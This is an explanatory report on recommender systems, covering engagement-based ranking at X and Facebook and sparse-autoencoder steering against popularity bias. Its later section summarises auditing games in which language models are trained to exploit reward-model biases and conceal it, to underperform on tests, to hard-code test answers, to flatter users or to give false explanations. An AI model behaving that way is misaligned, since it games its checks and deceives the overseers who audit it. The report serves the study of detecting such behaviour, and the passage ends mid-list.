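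The rebuilt network receives no information about the person who will see a post, so it gives the post the same score for every viewer. It also predicts very high probabilities, such as nearly 0.5 for a like on the matched posts, whereas posts in the whole collection averaged 39 likes per 2,108 views, or about 2 per cent. A threshold of 1 would therefore mean something quite different on the live system, so X would have to choose its own threshold.

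### Unreliable sources and false claims

Labels based on news sites show who published a story, not whether it is true. Li and Gao argue that this is the practical choice, because nobody has checked a new post when the system first ranks it. To test whether the gate also catches false claims, they had a language model rate 400 posts as misleading, unclear or not misleading. The gate demoted the posts rated misleading slightly less than the others.

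The result was the same for Community Notes, the fact-checks that X's users write. Li and Gao found 851 posts with notes, 805 of them rated misleading. The posts with notes relied less on quick reactions than similar posts without notes, so the gate would demote them slightly less. The study supports a claim about the reactions that unreliable sites attract, and Li and Gao say that the gate does not detect misinformation. They could make it demote misleading posts by adding a text classifier with a small influence on the score, but they trained that classifier on the same 400 posts and call it a proof of concept.

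A reply need not be thoughtful either. People can write "liar" under a post in a few seconds, or quote a post to invite others to mock someone. In the election data, posts with long texts and authors who appear on many users' lists drew relatively more replies, which fits Li and Gao's view. But posts with angry or disgusted language drew only very slightly more reposts relative to replies, so a gate on replies would do little about angry posts. It might even favour them, if Bier was right to blame the reply predictor for ragebait on X.

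### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook provides evidence from a live system. In late 2017, people were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. Metz, reporting on internal documents for CNN Business, describes a December 2017 plan to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). The metric gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took account of how closely the people involved were connected. Facebook launched it in early 2018. According to Gizmodo, Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as serving users' "happiness and health".

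*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook's ranking counted each emoji reaction five times as much as a like. Facebook reasoned that a reaction showed a stronger emotional impression than a like (Nieman Lab, 2021). But the system gave "angry" the same value as "love". If only these signals counted, a post with 30 angry reactions would earn 150 points and a post with 100 likes would earn 100.

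A Facebook employee warned early on that the feed could end up with a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to documents quoted in The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*.

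*How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that Facebook limited the spread of such content by lowering the score weight of angry reactions, and later set the weight to zero. A short blog summary, *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, adds that this had no effect on engagement. If so, the angry-reaction weight comes close to passing the test for a location, because changing it reduced the harm and disturbed little else. However, these accounts do not give the size of the reduction, and their evidence comes from leaked documents.

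Re-weighting worked at Facebook because the angry reaction was a separate signal linked to bad content, so engineers could lower its weight alone. Li and Gao searched through score weights in a simulation with four predictions, none of which separates angry readers from pleased ones, so no choice of weights could do the same. X's formula has many more signals, including reports and "not interested", so the right score weights there might help more than Li and Gao's results suggest.

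Facebook's MSI change also gives a reason to distrust replies as a sign of quality, since Facebook had meant it to encourage conversation. A 2019 report described by Nieman Lab found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns. According to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, political parties in the EU, Taiwan and India told Facebook's own researchers that the change had forced them to be more negative. The parties may have exaggerated how much the change forced them to do this, but their complaint suggests that they had noticed what the formula rewarded. When Twitter published its score weights in 2023, the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen called the importance of replies "very similar" to MSI, in a post quoted in Messing (2023), *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*.

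Facebook held back some fixes because it feared losing engagement, according to Newser. This incentive is common. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) explains that feeds ranked by engagement keep more users in the long run than chronological feeds, even though the posts with the highest predicted engagement are often clickbait, scams or misinformation.

Facebook defended MSI through its spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said that the company had tested several versions and done significant research before the launch, as Canal Meio reports. That work does not address what its data scientists found after the launch. Facebook also attributed partisan divisions to history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* (2021). That may well be right about how divided people are, but the finding about angry reactions concerned which posts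 the feed spread, which Facebook could change by changing one number.

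## What sparse autoencoders find inside recommenders

Facebook's engineers could lower the score weight of the angry emoji because it was already a separate signal, but most harmful patterns have no separate signal. If a network favours body-image videos, that preference lies somewhere in the activity between its input and its predictions, mixed with everything else the network represents, so an engineer has to isolate it before changing it.

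A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a few active units from a large dictionary. Ideally, each unit stands for one recognisable property, such as a genre. Researchers have mostly used the method on language models, but since 2024 several teams have applied it to recommenders. Popularity bias is the only harm they have traced from internal units to a correction.

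### Recording, training, labelling and steering

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a sparse autoencoder called RecSAE. They run a trained recommender on many users without changing its parameters, and save the list of 64 numbers, x, that represents each user just before the recommender compares that user with the items.

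The autoencoder's encoder subtracts a learned offset b from x and multiplies the result by a matrix, which gives one value for each of 1,024 units. A top-K rule keeps the K highest values, here eight, and sets the others to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions of the surviving units, each multiplied by its value:

a = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec a + b

Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to reduce

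loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × L_aux

The first term is the squared distance between the original list and the rebuilt one. The second term, L_aux, trains units that never reach the top eight to rebuild the error the active units leave. Without it, these units would stay useless, because the first term doesn't correct them.

The earlier example has three overlapping features: body image at (1, 0), fitness advice at (−0.5, 0.87) and cooking at (−0.5, −0.87). An autoencoder with one unit for each feature, no offset and K = 1 keeps only the largest unit value. A user at (0.8, 0) produces the values 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. The autoencoder keeps the 0.8, and the decoder reproduces (0.8, 0) exactly. A user with 0.8 of body image and 0.3 of fitness advice is at (0.65, 0.26), which gives 0.65, −0.10 and −0.55. The decoder returns (0.65, 0), so the interest in fitness is lost, and the loss is 0.26² ≈ 0.07.

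Wang and colleagues then label each unit using five of the ten cases in which it was most active. One method picks the most distinctive term in the items' titles and categories. The other shows the items to a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and asks for a one-sentence description. The language model then uses the description to predict how active the unit will be in the other five cases and in five where it was inactive. A label counts as verified if at least eight of the ten predictions are right. Coin flips would verify a label 5.5 per cent of the time, or for about 56 of the 1,024 units.

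A label describes only a correlation. To test whether a unit influences what users see, the researchers steer it by changing its value, running the decoder and replacing x with the new x̂.

### Item numbers instead of words

A researcher studying a language model can read the words that activate a unit and guess its meaning. The recommenders in these experiments receive only identifiers for films such as *Notting Hill*, so the researcher has to add titles and genres afterwards. If such a model represents romantic comedy, it learned to do so from records of who watched which films.

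Meaning in a recommender also depends on the match between a user and an item, so an autoencoder that rebuilds each embedding fairly well may still damage the recommendations. In the earlier example, the user at (0.8, 0.6) and the post at (0.6, 0.8) had a dot product of 0.96. If the rebuilt post is off by (−0.08, −0.06), the dot product falls to 0.86. An error of (−0.06, 0.08) is the same size, so the loss above treats it the same, but it is at right angles to the user and leaves the dot product at 0.96.

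Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, add a second penalty to the autoencoder's training. They compute the recommender's prediction for a sample of user–item pairs twice, once from the original embeddings and once from the autoencoder's reconstructions, and penalise the squared difference. This trains the autoencoder to preserve the recommender's predictions as well as the embeddings.

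Arviv and colleagues (AAAI 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on matrix factorisation, which takes the dot product of a user's and an item's embedding, and neural collaborative filtering, which passes both embeddings through a small network. They rewrote 20 numbers as 22 units for films and 100 numbers as 70 units for music. GPT-4.5 labelled the units. With matrix factorisation, all 50 films that most activated the horror unit were horror films, and the same was true for comedy and science fiction. The share was 52 per cent for crime and 48 per cent for animation. Neural collaborative filtering had a unit for 1990s action films but none for action films in general.

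Both recommenders also had a unit that responded to popular films. In matrix factorisation, the ten films that activated it most were on average in the top 4.35 per cent by popularity, and in neural collaborative filtering they were in the top 1.04 per cent.

### Genres, decades and single films

These percentages cover only the items that activate a unit most, so a horror unit could score perfectly and still miss most horror films. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) also measured these misses. They trained two transformers, GPTRec and BERT4Rec, to predict the next film or song in a user's history, then rewrote the 64 numbers that the first layer produces at each position as 2,048 units. To keep most units inactive, they penalised the sum of the unit values instead of using a top-K rule.

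In GPTRec, trained on the MovieLens-20M film ratings, the horror unit was active on 88.5 per cent of horror films, but the crime unit was active on only 34 per cent of crime films. Across genres, the correlation between the best-matching unit's value and whether a film belonged to the genre averaged 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best of the layer's original 64 numbers. The autoencoder's average could be inflated because it has more units to choose from, but it stayed about the same for any dictionary above 256 units. Pop music was an exception, since one of the original numbers matched it better than any unit did.

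Some units matched properties the researchers had not looked for in advance, such as Japanese animation, non-English films, and 1980s films of any genre.

RecSAE has the widest coverage. Wang and colleagues applied it to a matrix factorisation model, a model that works on the graph of users and items, and two models of sequences of users' interactions. They used data on groceries, films, music and local businesses. In SASRec, one of the sequence models, they found units for gluten-free baking mixes, Star Trek films, Korean pop and restaurants in Philadelphia. Three experts rated the relevance of 100 of the best labels at an average of 3.89 out of 4, although they agreed with one another only fairly well.

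With labels from Llama, RecSAE produced between 63 and 227 verified concepts for each combination of recommender and dataset, compared with 1 to 11 for the original 64 numbers. Most of this gain comes from having sixteen times as many units. Over all sixteen combinations, the autoencoders produced 2,077 verified concepts from 16,384 units, or 13 per cent, and the original numbers produced 85 from 1,024, or 8 per cent. Coin-flip guessing would pass 5.5 per cent of units. RecSAE finds many convincing units, but most of its units have no label that passes. The published counts for films and music are identical for two of the recommenders, which looks like a copying error.

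### Turning a unit up or down

These methods work best for steering recommendations. Klenitskiy and colleagues took a user who was recommended mainly action films and thrillers and set the science-fiction unit to 5, which is higher than almost any value in the data. Every recommendation became science fiction, but most were still action films or thrillers too. For another user, who was recommended only science fiction, a value of −2 removed the genre entirely. Across all users, the share of the target genre rose steadily with the value of its unit. Settings between −2 and 2 usually reduced ranking accuracy by less than 10 per cent, while settings above 5 or below −5 could reduce it much more.

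In RecSAE's test on SASRec and film data, multiplying a unit's value by ten raised the share of lists with a matching film from 35.7 to 47.5 per cent among users for whom the unit was active. Multiplying it by −10 lowered the share to 3.8 per cent. The share for unrelated concepts changed by at most half a percentage point.

Other recommenders resist steering. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, worked with two models that compress everything a user has interacted with into one embedding and expand it again into scores for all items. ELSA is linear, while MultVAE is a deeper network that represents each user as a probability distribution. The team trained 288 sparse autoencoders on them. To steer, they scale a user's unit values to add up to 1 and mix in the chosen unit:

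new values = (1 − α) × old values + α × (1 for the chosen unit, 0 for the rest)

With α = 0.15, a user with values of 0.6 and 0.4 on two units and 0 on the "love story" unit ends up with 0.51 and 0.34 on the first two and 0.15 on "love story". For a user who liked classic Hollywood films, this change added *Titanic* to the recommendations, but also *Casablanca*.

Spišák and colleagues linked units to tags that users had written, such as "Quentin Tarantino". Steering with the unit that best represented a tag worked well in ELSA but failed completely in MultVAE, because the same unit was the best match for many tags. Choosing the unit most specific to each tag helped somewhat. MultVAE's units were the most selective of all by one of their measures, so a unit's labels do not reliably show whether steering with it will work. Spišák and colleagues conclude that not every recommender suits the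 method and call the claims of an earlier version of RecSAE too optimistic.

### Popularity bias, from units to correction

Ahmadov and Mansoury, of Delft University of Technology, go further than the other teams because they start from a harm. They presented their method, PopSteer, in *Opening the Black Box* (2025) and in a longer version, *From Insight to Intervention* (2026). Both papers apply a top-K autoencoder to the user embeddings of SASRec, the sequence model that RecSAE also covers.

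The researchers first create artificial users with extreme tastes, because real users mix popular items with obscure ones. In the 2026 version, popular items are the tenth of the catalogue with the most interactions, and unpopular items are the tenth with the fewest. The researchers create 409,600 artificial users of each kind and give each a history of 50 items drawn at random from one group. They don't use these users in training, but run them through the trained recommender and autoencoder and record how active each unit is.

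They then rank the units by Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

d = (μ_pop − μ_unpop) / √((σ²_pop + σ²_unpop) / 2)

Here μ is the unit's average value over a group and σ is its standard deviation. A unit that averages 1.2 for users who prefer popular items and 0.4 for users who prefer unpopular ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both groups, has d = 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. A negative d means the unit is more active, on average, for users who prefer unpopular items.

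For a real user, PopSteer lowers the units with d above a threshold β and raises those with d below −β. The size of the change depends on the unit's rank and its usual spread:

new value = old value ∓ w × σ, where w = α × |d| / (largest |d|)

If the largest |d| is 4 and α is 3, the unit with d = 2 gets w = 3 × 2/4 = 1.5. If the unit's standard deviation among real users is 0.5, a value of 1.1 falls by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, to 0.35. The decoder turns the changed values into a new user embedding, and the recommender scores the items as usual. Changing a unit by a number of standard deviations keeps its value within the normal range more often than setting it to zero would.

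The researchers checked the ranking on real users. The ten users who most activated the top popularity unit had a larger number of popular items in their histories than the median user, and the ten who most activated the top unpopularity unit had a smaller number. Lowering the popularity units by one standard deviation spread recommendations more evenly over the catalogue, and lowering the unpopularity units made them less even.

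The 2025 version gives the clearest figures for the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. It measures accuracy by nDCG, which is higher when the item a user went on to choose appears nearer the top of the list. It measures fairness by the Gini index, which is 0 when all items get equal exposure and close to 1 when a few items get nearly all of it. The table shows the effect of steering all 4,096 units, and of adding random noise to them instead.

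| | Accuracy (nDCG) | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Films, unchanged | 0.117 | 0.749 |
| Films, PopSteer | 0.111 | 0.668 |
| Films, random noise | 0.111 | 0.739 |
| Music, unchanged | 0.625 | 0.586 |
| Music, PopSteer | 0.604 | 0.483 |
| Music, random noise | 0.602 | 0.588 |

PopSteer reduced accuracy by 5 per cent on films and 3 per cent on music. Adding noise instead reduced accuracy by about as much but made exposure hardly any fairer, so PopSteer's fairness gain depends on changing the units in the right direction.

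Choosing the right units seemed to matter more on music than on films. On music, the 1,024 highest-ranked units produced almost two thirds of the gain. On films, they lowered the Gini index only from 0.749 to 0.747. The largest improvement there came from the last 1,024 units, which had the weakest connection with popularity and received the smallest adjustments, so many small changes may have added up. The 2026 version instead reports a sharp improvement on films after changing only a few units, but it uses a different autoencoder and different definitions of popular and unpopular items.

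The 2026 version also applied the same adjustments to randomly chosen units. With β = 1, PopSteer brought the Gini index to 0.670 on films and 0.791 on beer reviews, while random units reached 0.744 and 0.844. The gap was smaller on Yelp's restaurant data (0.814 against 0.827), and with β = 1.5 random units did slightly better there than the chosen ones (0.823 against 0.825). Ahmadov and Mansoury write that PopSteer wins consistently on all the datasets, but the Yelp result at β = 1.5 contradicts this. They also found that the autoencoder's activity for real Yelp users already resembled its activity for the artificial users with unpopular tastes, and that steering hardly changed it, which may explain the weaker result.

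The PopSteer paper also compares its method with others that don't use the model's internals. One of these divides each item's score by 1 + αρ, where ρ is the item's popularity relative to the most popular item and α sets the strength of the penalty. On the film and beer datasets, PopSteer made exposure fairer than these methods did, at nearly the same accuracy. On Yelp, the division rule and one other method made exposure fairer than PopSteer did but lost more accuracy. Lowering the popularity units harmed accuracy sooner than raising the unpopularity units did, so an operator would do better to rely on raising the unpopularity units.

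### What a popularity unit establishes

The evidence suggests that the recommender represents something closely related to popularity and that changing this representation changes the recommendations. This is not enough to conclude that popularity is its learned objective.

Any accurate recommender would represent popularity. If half of all users have watched one film and one in a thousand has watched another, the first is the better guess for a user we know nothing about. A unit for popularity would therefore appear even in a system that gave popular items exactly the exposure that users' choices justify.

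Influence on the output is weaker evidence than it seems. SASRec scores an item by comparing its embedding with the user's, so nearly any change to the user embedding moves some scores. PopSteer's result is more informative because its changes move the scores of popular and unpopular items in opposite directions, and do so better than changes to random units on two of three datasets.

PopSteer's units also respond to users, whereas the popularity unit that Arviv and colleagues found responds to items. Lowering PopSteer's units treats users as if their tastes were more obscure than their history shows. This will suit users whose niche interests the system has overlooked but annoy those who simply like blockbusters. We also cannot be sure that the units represent popularity itself. Popular films may share other properties, such as a genre or a large budget, and drawing them at random does not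 remove those differences.

To show that the learned objective favours popularity, researchers would need to compare items that similar users choose equally often but that differ greatly in overall popularity. If the system ranks the more popular item higher, it favours popularity more than users' tastes justify. PopSteer offers some indirect evidence. One of its settings raised SASRec's accuracy on Yelp by about 2.5 per cent, which suggests that the original model ranked popular items too high. But the gain is small, and it came on the dataset where the chosen units had the least advantage over random ones.

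### Units that split or fall silent

Even a well-labelled unit may cover less than its label implies. As the dictionary grows, one broad property can split into several narrow units, which is called feature splitting. Klenitskiy and colleagues found a unit for the whole Star Wars series, but they also found one that responded almost only to Episode I and another that responded almost only to Episode IV, with no overlap between the two. An operator who turned down one of the single-episode units would not suppress the rest of the series.

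Feature absorption is harder to notice. An autoencoder might have one unit for body-image videos and a narrower one for crash diets. Activating both for a crash-diet video uses two of the eight active units that the top-K rule allows. If the narrow unit's direction already includes the body-image part, the general unit can stay inactive. An engineer who turned down the "body image" unit would then demote gym videos but not crash-diet videos.

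Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, tried a design meant to prevent this, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which Arviv and colleagues also use. Their autoencoder has 50 units, and training requires the first 5 to rebuild the embedding on their own, then the first 10, and so on up to 50. The early units therefore have to capture broad properties, because they cannot rely on later ones to fill gaps. The recommender was a matrix factorisation model of Amazon's fashion products, with 20 numbers per embedding. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled most of the first 22 units "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry" or something similarly general, while the last 14 had more specific labels, such as types of footwear.

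Six units responded to women's clothing. Raising them by half increased the share of women's products in the top 50 from 53 to 54 per cent, and halving them reduced it to 52 per cent. Each change amounts to half a product per list. Alfasi and colleagues tested 50 users and did not compare the effect with that of six random units. The result shows at most a slight influence, although they call the units a controllable axis. They did not measure splitting or absorption, so we cannot tell whether the nested design prevented them here. The nested autoencoder ranked products about as accurately as an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and they acknowledge that its benefits may not hold for larger dictionaries.

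### What the rebuilt activity leaves out

An autoencoder can reveal only the information it reconstructs. When Wang and colleagues replaced SASRec's user embeddings with the autoencoder's reconstructions, accuracy fell by 9 per cent on groceries and 7 per cent on films. On music, all four recommenders lost between 21 and 24 per cent of their accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the team's description of performance as largely stable. The information missing from the reconstructions may be unimportant noise, or it may contain the behaviour an investigator is looking for.

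Allowing more active units reduces the error. Klenitskiy and colleagues lost only 2 per cent of accuracy when they used an average of 102 active units to describe a layer of 64 numbers, but 13 per cent when they cut the average to about nine. PopSteer's autoencoders rebuilt user embeddings, also of 64 numbers, almost perfectly with between 36 and 56 active units. Descriptions of 36 to 102 units are sparse relative to the size of the dictionary, but they are not short.

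Spišák and colleagues found that how well a sparse autoencoder preserves accuracy depends on the recommender. For ELSA with user embeddings of 1,024 numbers, an autoencoder with 32 active units preserved 94 per cent of the accuracy, and a loss based on the angle between embeddings raised this to 97 per cent. The same loss greatly reduced accuracy for MultVAE, which does not use only the angles of its embeddings.

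### Simpler methods and an untrained control

Researchers who already know which property they are looking for may not need a sparse autoencoder. They can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the model's activity separates, say, science fiction from other films. Klenitskiy and colleagues compared the two methods and found that the probes matched genres much better than the autoencoder's units did, with an average correlation of 0.7 against 0.44. For steering, the two were about equally good on science fiction, action and fantasy, but the probe did better on children's films and the autoencoder on westerns.

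The PopSteer researchers knew from the start that they were looking for popularity, so they could have subtracted the average embedding of the artificial users with unpopular tastes from that of the users with popular tastes and steered along the difference. Neither version of PopSteer reports this comparison, so the autoencoder may have been unnecessary. The advantage of an autoencoder is that it can find properties nobody thought to label, as with the unit for Japanese animation.

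Another useful control is to train the same autoencoder on a recommender whose parameters are still random. Any unit that also appears there is weak evidence of what the recommender learned. For item embeddings, such as those of Alfasi and colleagues, this control should not produce convincing genre units, since random embeddings place two horror films no closer together than a horror film and a comedy. User representations could produce them, because even an untrained network builds these representations from the items in a user's history, and people who watch one horror film often watch others. Units for single films could also appear without training the recommender, because every film has its own fixed embedding. Klenitskiy and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compare their units with the original numbers in the trained model's representations, which does not rule out that the units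 come from users' histories or fixed embeddings rather than from training.

### From film ratings to live feeds

All these experiments use public datasets, most of them about entertainment or shopping, and models far smaller than those of the large platforms.

| Study | Recommenders | Numbers per embedding | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four, of three types | 64 | 1,024 |
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | GPTRec, BERT4Rec | 64 | 2,048 |
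| Arviv and colleagues | Matrix factorisation, neural collaborative filtering | 20 or 100 | 22 or 70 |
| Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2025 | SASRec | 64 | 4,096 |
| Spišák and colleagues | ELSA, MultVAE | 256 to 2,048 | 2 to 8 per number |
| Alfasi and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | 20 | 50 |

Computation is probably not the main obstacle to using the method on a live feed. Wang and colleagues point out that the size of the autoencoder depends on the length of the embedding, not the size of the whole recommender. With sixteen autoencoder units for each number in the embedding, a 64-number embedding needs two matrices of about 65,000 entries each. They leave tests on industrial systems, which have separate retrieval and ranking stages, to future work.

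The data are a greater obstacle. The largest catalogue in these studies, Amazon Fashion, has about 182,000 products after filtering, while the demonstration that comes with Phoenix has about 537,000 sports posts. Films keep their genres and audiences for decades, but posts go out of date within days, so the units of a live feed's model would need frequent relabelling. Most of the models studied also predict one thing, such as the next item, while X's network predicts dozens of reactions, so a unit might raise the probability of a reply and lower that of a like.

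The labels in these experiments are genres, product categories, tags and popularity counts. A platform looking for a unit that promotes self-harm or extreme dieting would first need reliable labels for those themes. X has classifiers that could supply some, but it doesn't publish how they assign labels. None of these studies shows that an autoencoder can find a harmful theme in a recommender, and none tests its corrections on people using a live service.

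## Testing whether auditors can find a hidden objective

When someone searches a working recommender for a learned objective, they have no known answer to check the result against. If an engineer looks for a preference for body-image videos in a live feed's model and finds nothing, the model may have no such preference, or the method may be unable to detect it.

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that a model has no hidden objective if the method usually finds the ones that exist. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a ranker favours body-image videos more than its users' tastes justify, and the method never gives a false alarm. If the method finds nine in ten such preferences, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) = 9 per cent. If it finds three in ten, the chance is still 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.50) = 41 per cent.

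Researchers can't measure how often auditors find hidden objectives in deployed systems, so they train a model to have an objective they chose and let auditors who don't know it search for it. They call this an auditing game. The games described below all use language models.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a well-known game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. A reward model can have biases, such as giving higher scores to answers with some irrelevant property. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores by exploiting such biases, and to conceal this objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of biases as 52.

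*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes their success partly to inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder. The game also introduced a questioning method, which later work adopted, where the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, because training to conceal the objective may affect only the model's own replies.

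Auditors did worse in another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues. The auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

A game with four teams cannot show how much each method contributed, and a team cannot play again once it knows the answer. Later studies therefore use automated auditors.

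### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly released language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using one of two methods (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

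The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text, with a helper that writes many prompts | 58.0% |
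| Have the model write the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Write the first words of the model's reply (prefilling), with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steer the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's input and output text. Tools that use its internal activity did less well. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates the activity of a middle layer into words, gave little benefit. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stricter training against admissions.

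The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Text continuation with a helper had a success rate of 86.6 per cent on one group of models trained on documents, which is unsurprising because these models had learned to continue such documents. The average across all tools was only 22.2 per cent on models trained on conversations and then trained more strictly not to admit the behaviour. At that rate, a search that found nothing would lower the 50 per cent chance in the earlier example only to 44 per cent.

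Sometimes the auditor had the right evidence and did not use it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about code. In another case, the auditor found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and 1 of 16 without it. It found the scepticism in 15 runs when it used text continuation with a helper.

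### When the model can describe its own behaviour

Questioning works well when a model can describe its hidden behaviour. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained some models to answer as if they knew the user's gender while denying that they knew it. When the auditor wrote the start of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it, the auditor guessed the secret more than 90 per cent of the time in two of three settings. Autoencoders and the logit lens also helped, but less.

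Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question about a secret without using that secret, so its internal activity may not contain it at that moment. This would be less of an obstacle in a ranker, which has to score every candidate, because any preference that changes a score must affect the computation.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in medical models, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Across the 163 models they audited, an auditor without access to the model's internals did better when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). All three internal tools helped reveal racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the auditor worse at finding age bias.

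### When the model cannot explain itself

The closest case to a ranker is *Pando*, a benchmark by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026). They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields that describe each case. Each model's hidden rule used between one and four of the fields. An automated auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

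The researchers also trained some models to explain their real rule, others to give a false explanation based on irrelevant fields, and a third group to give only the decision. The table shows how often the auditor predicted a decision correctly with each type of extra information.

| Extra information | Honest explanations | False explanations | No explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
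| What the model says when prompted to explain | 81.8% | 73.1% | 76.4% |
| Gradient attribution | 75.8% | 77.6% | 77.9% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching is a refined form of gradient attribution. When the models' explanations of their own behaviour were honest, asking for those explanations worked best. When the explanations were false or missing, relevance patching was the best of these methods, but it added less than five points. It helped more with identifying which fields the rule used. On a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields, an auditor using it without explanations scored 78 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for an auditor with no extra information.

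Autoencoders and the logit lens did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that the logit lens's output depended mostly on which field it was applied to, and hardly on whether that field affected the decision. The opposite was true of relevance patching.

Accuracy also fell quickly as the rules used more fields. Relevance patching reached 96.6 per cent accuracy on rules with one field but 60.8 per cent on rules with four, hardly better than always guessing the more common answer, which can be right up to 60 per cent of the time. Relevance patching's lead was largest, at about ten points, when the auditor saw only three decisions. A ranker's operator can collect millions of scores, so internal methods may add less in that setting.

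### How much the planting method matters

Training can also make a planted behaviour artificially easy to find. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to identify it from the models' internal activity. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. It identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average in models trained directly, but only 16.3 per cent of the time in models that had learned the quirk by imitating those models' answers.

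When the researchers instead mixed the quirk into the model's original training, the rate was 10.8 per cent. This case is probably the most relevant to recommenders, which learn their preferences from their whole training log rather than from a short round of extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with naturally occurring ones.

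The best results in Szablewski and colleagues' study usually required a copy of the model from before it learned the quirk. Kocher and colleagues show that such a copy can help even without access to the model's internal activity. They run both versions on the same ordinary web text and subtract the old model's score for each possible next word from the new model's. They then find the words whose scores most often increase the most. A model trained on documents about cakes, for example, may score "cake" higher than the old model does, even in unrelated text. For models with planted biases, these words pointed to roughly a third of the biases.

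### What carries over to recommenders

The most successful methods in these tests don't work on most recommenders. A ranker like Phoenix outputs predictions rather than text, so an auditor cannot ask it about a hidden objective, write the start of its reply or have it generate the user's side of a conversation. Searching the training data is also harder. A language model's training data may include documents that describe the planted behaviour, but click logs don't state an objective in words.

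Gradient attribution carries over to recommenders because it needs only a numerical output and access to the parameters. Comparing two versions of a model also carries over. An operator could run an older and a newer copy of the ranker on the same histories and candidates, then see which themes gained most. X trains Phoenix continuously, so successive copies would show gradual changes. The comparison would miss a preference present in both copies.

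Recommenders built on language models lie between the two. An auditor can ask such a system why it chose a video, but the answer may be wrong. In Zhong and colleagues' test, relying on false explanations was slightly worse than having none.

Searches of research preprints found no test in which auditors look for a planted objective in a recommender, though companies may have run such tests without publishing them. The closest match is *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), which tests language models that choose among options such as job applicants. It makes a measurably worse version of the best option, adds a biasing cue to that version, and checks whether the model chooses it. The researchers put the cue in the options themselves, so the test measures how easily a recommender is misled and does not require anyone to find a hidden objective.

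### A test for a recommender

The following design is an illustration with invented numbers. It uses a log of video views in which each video has one of 40 labelled themes.

1. The researchers set aside part of the log and train a clean ranker on the rest to predict whether a user will finish a video.
2. They pick a theme at random, say body image, and a bonus δ, say 0.3. For a body-image video that the clean ranker gives probability p, the target p′ is given by ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + δ. A probability of 0.10 becomes 0.13.
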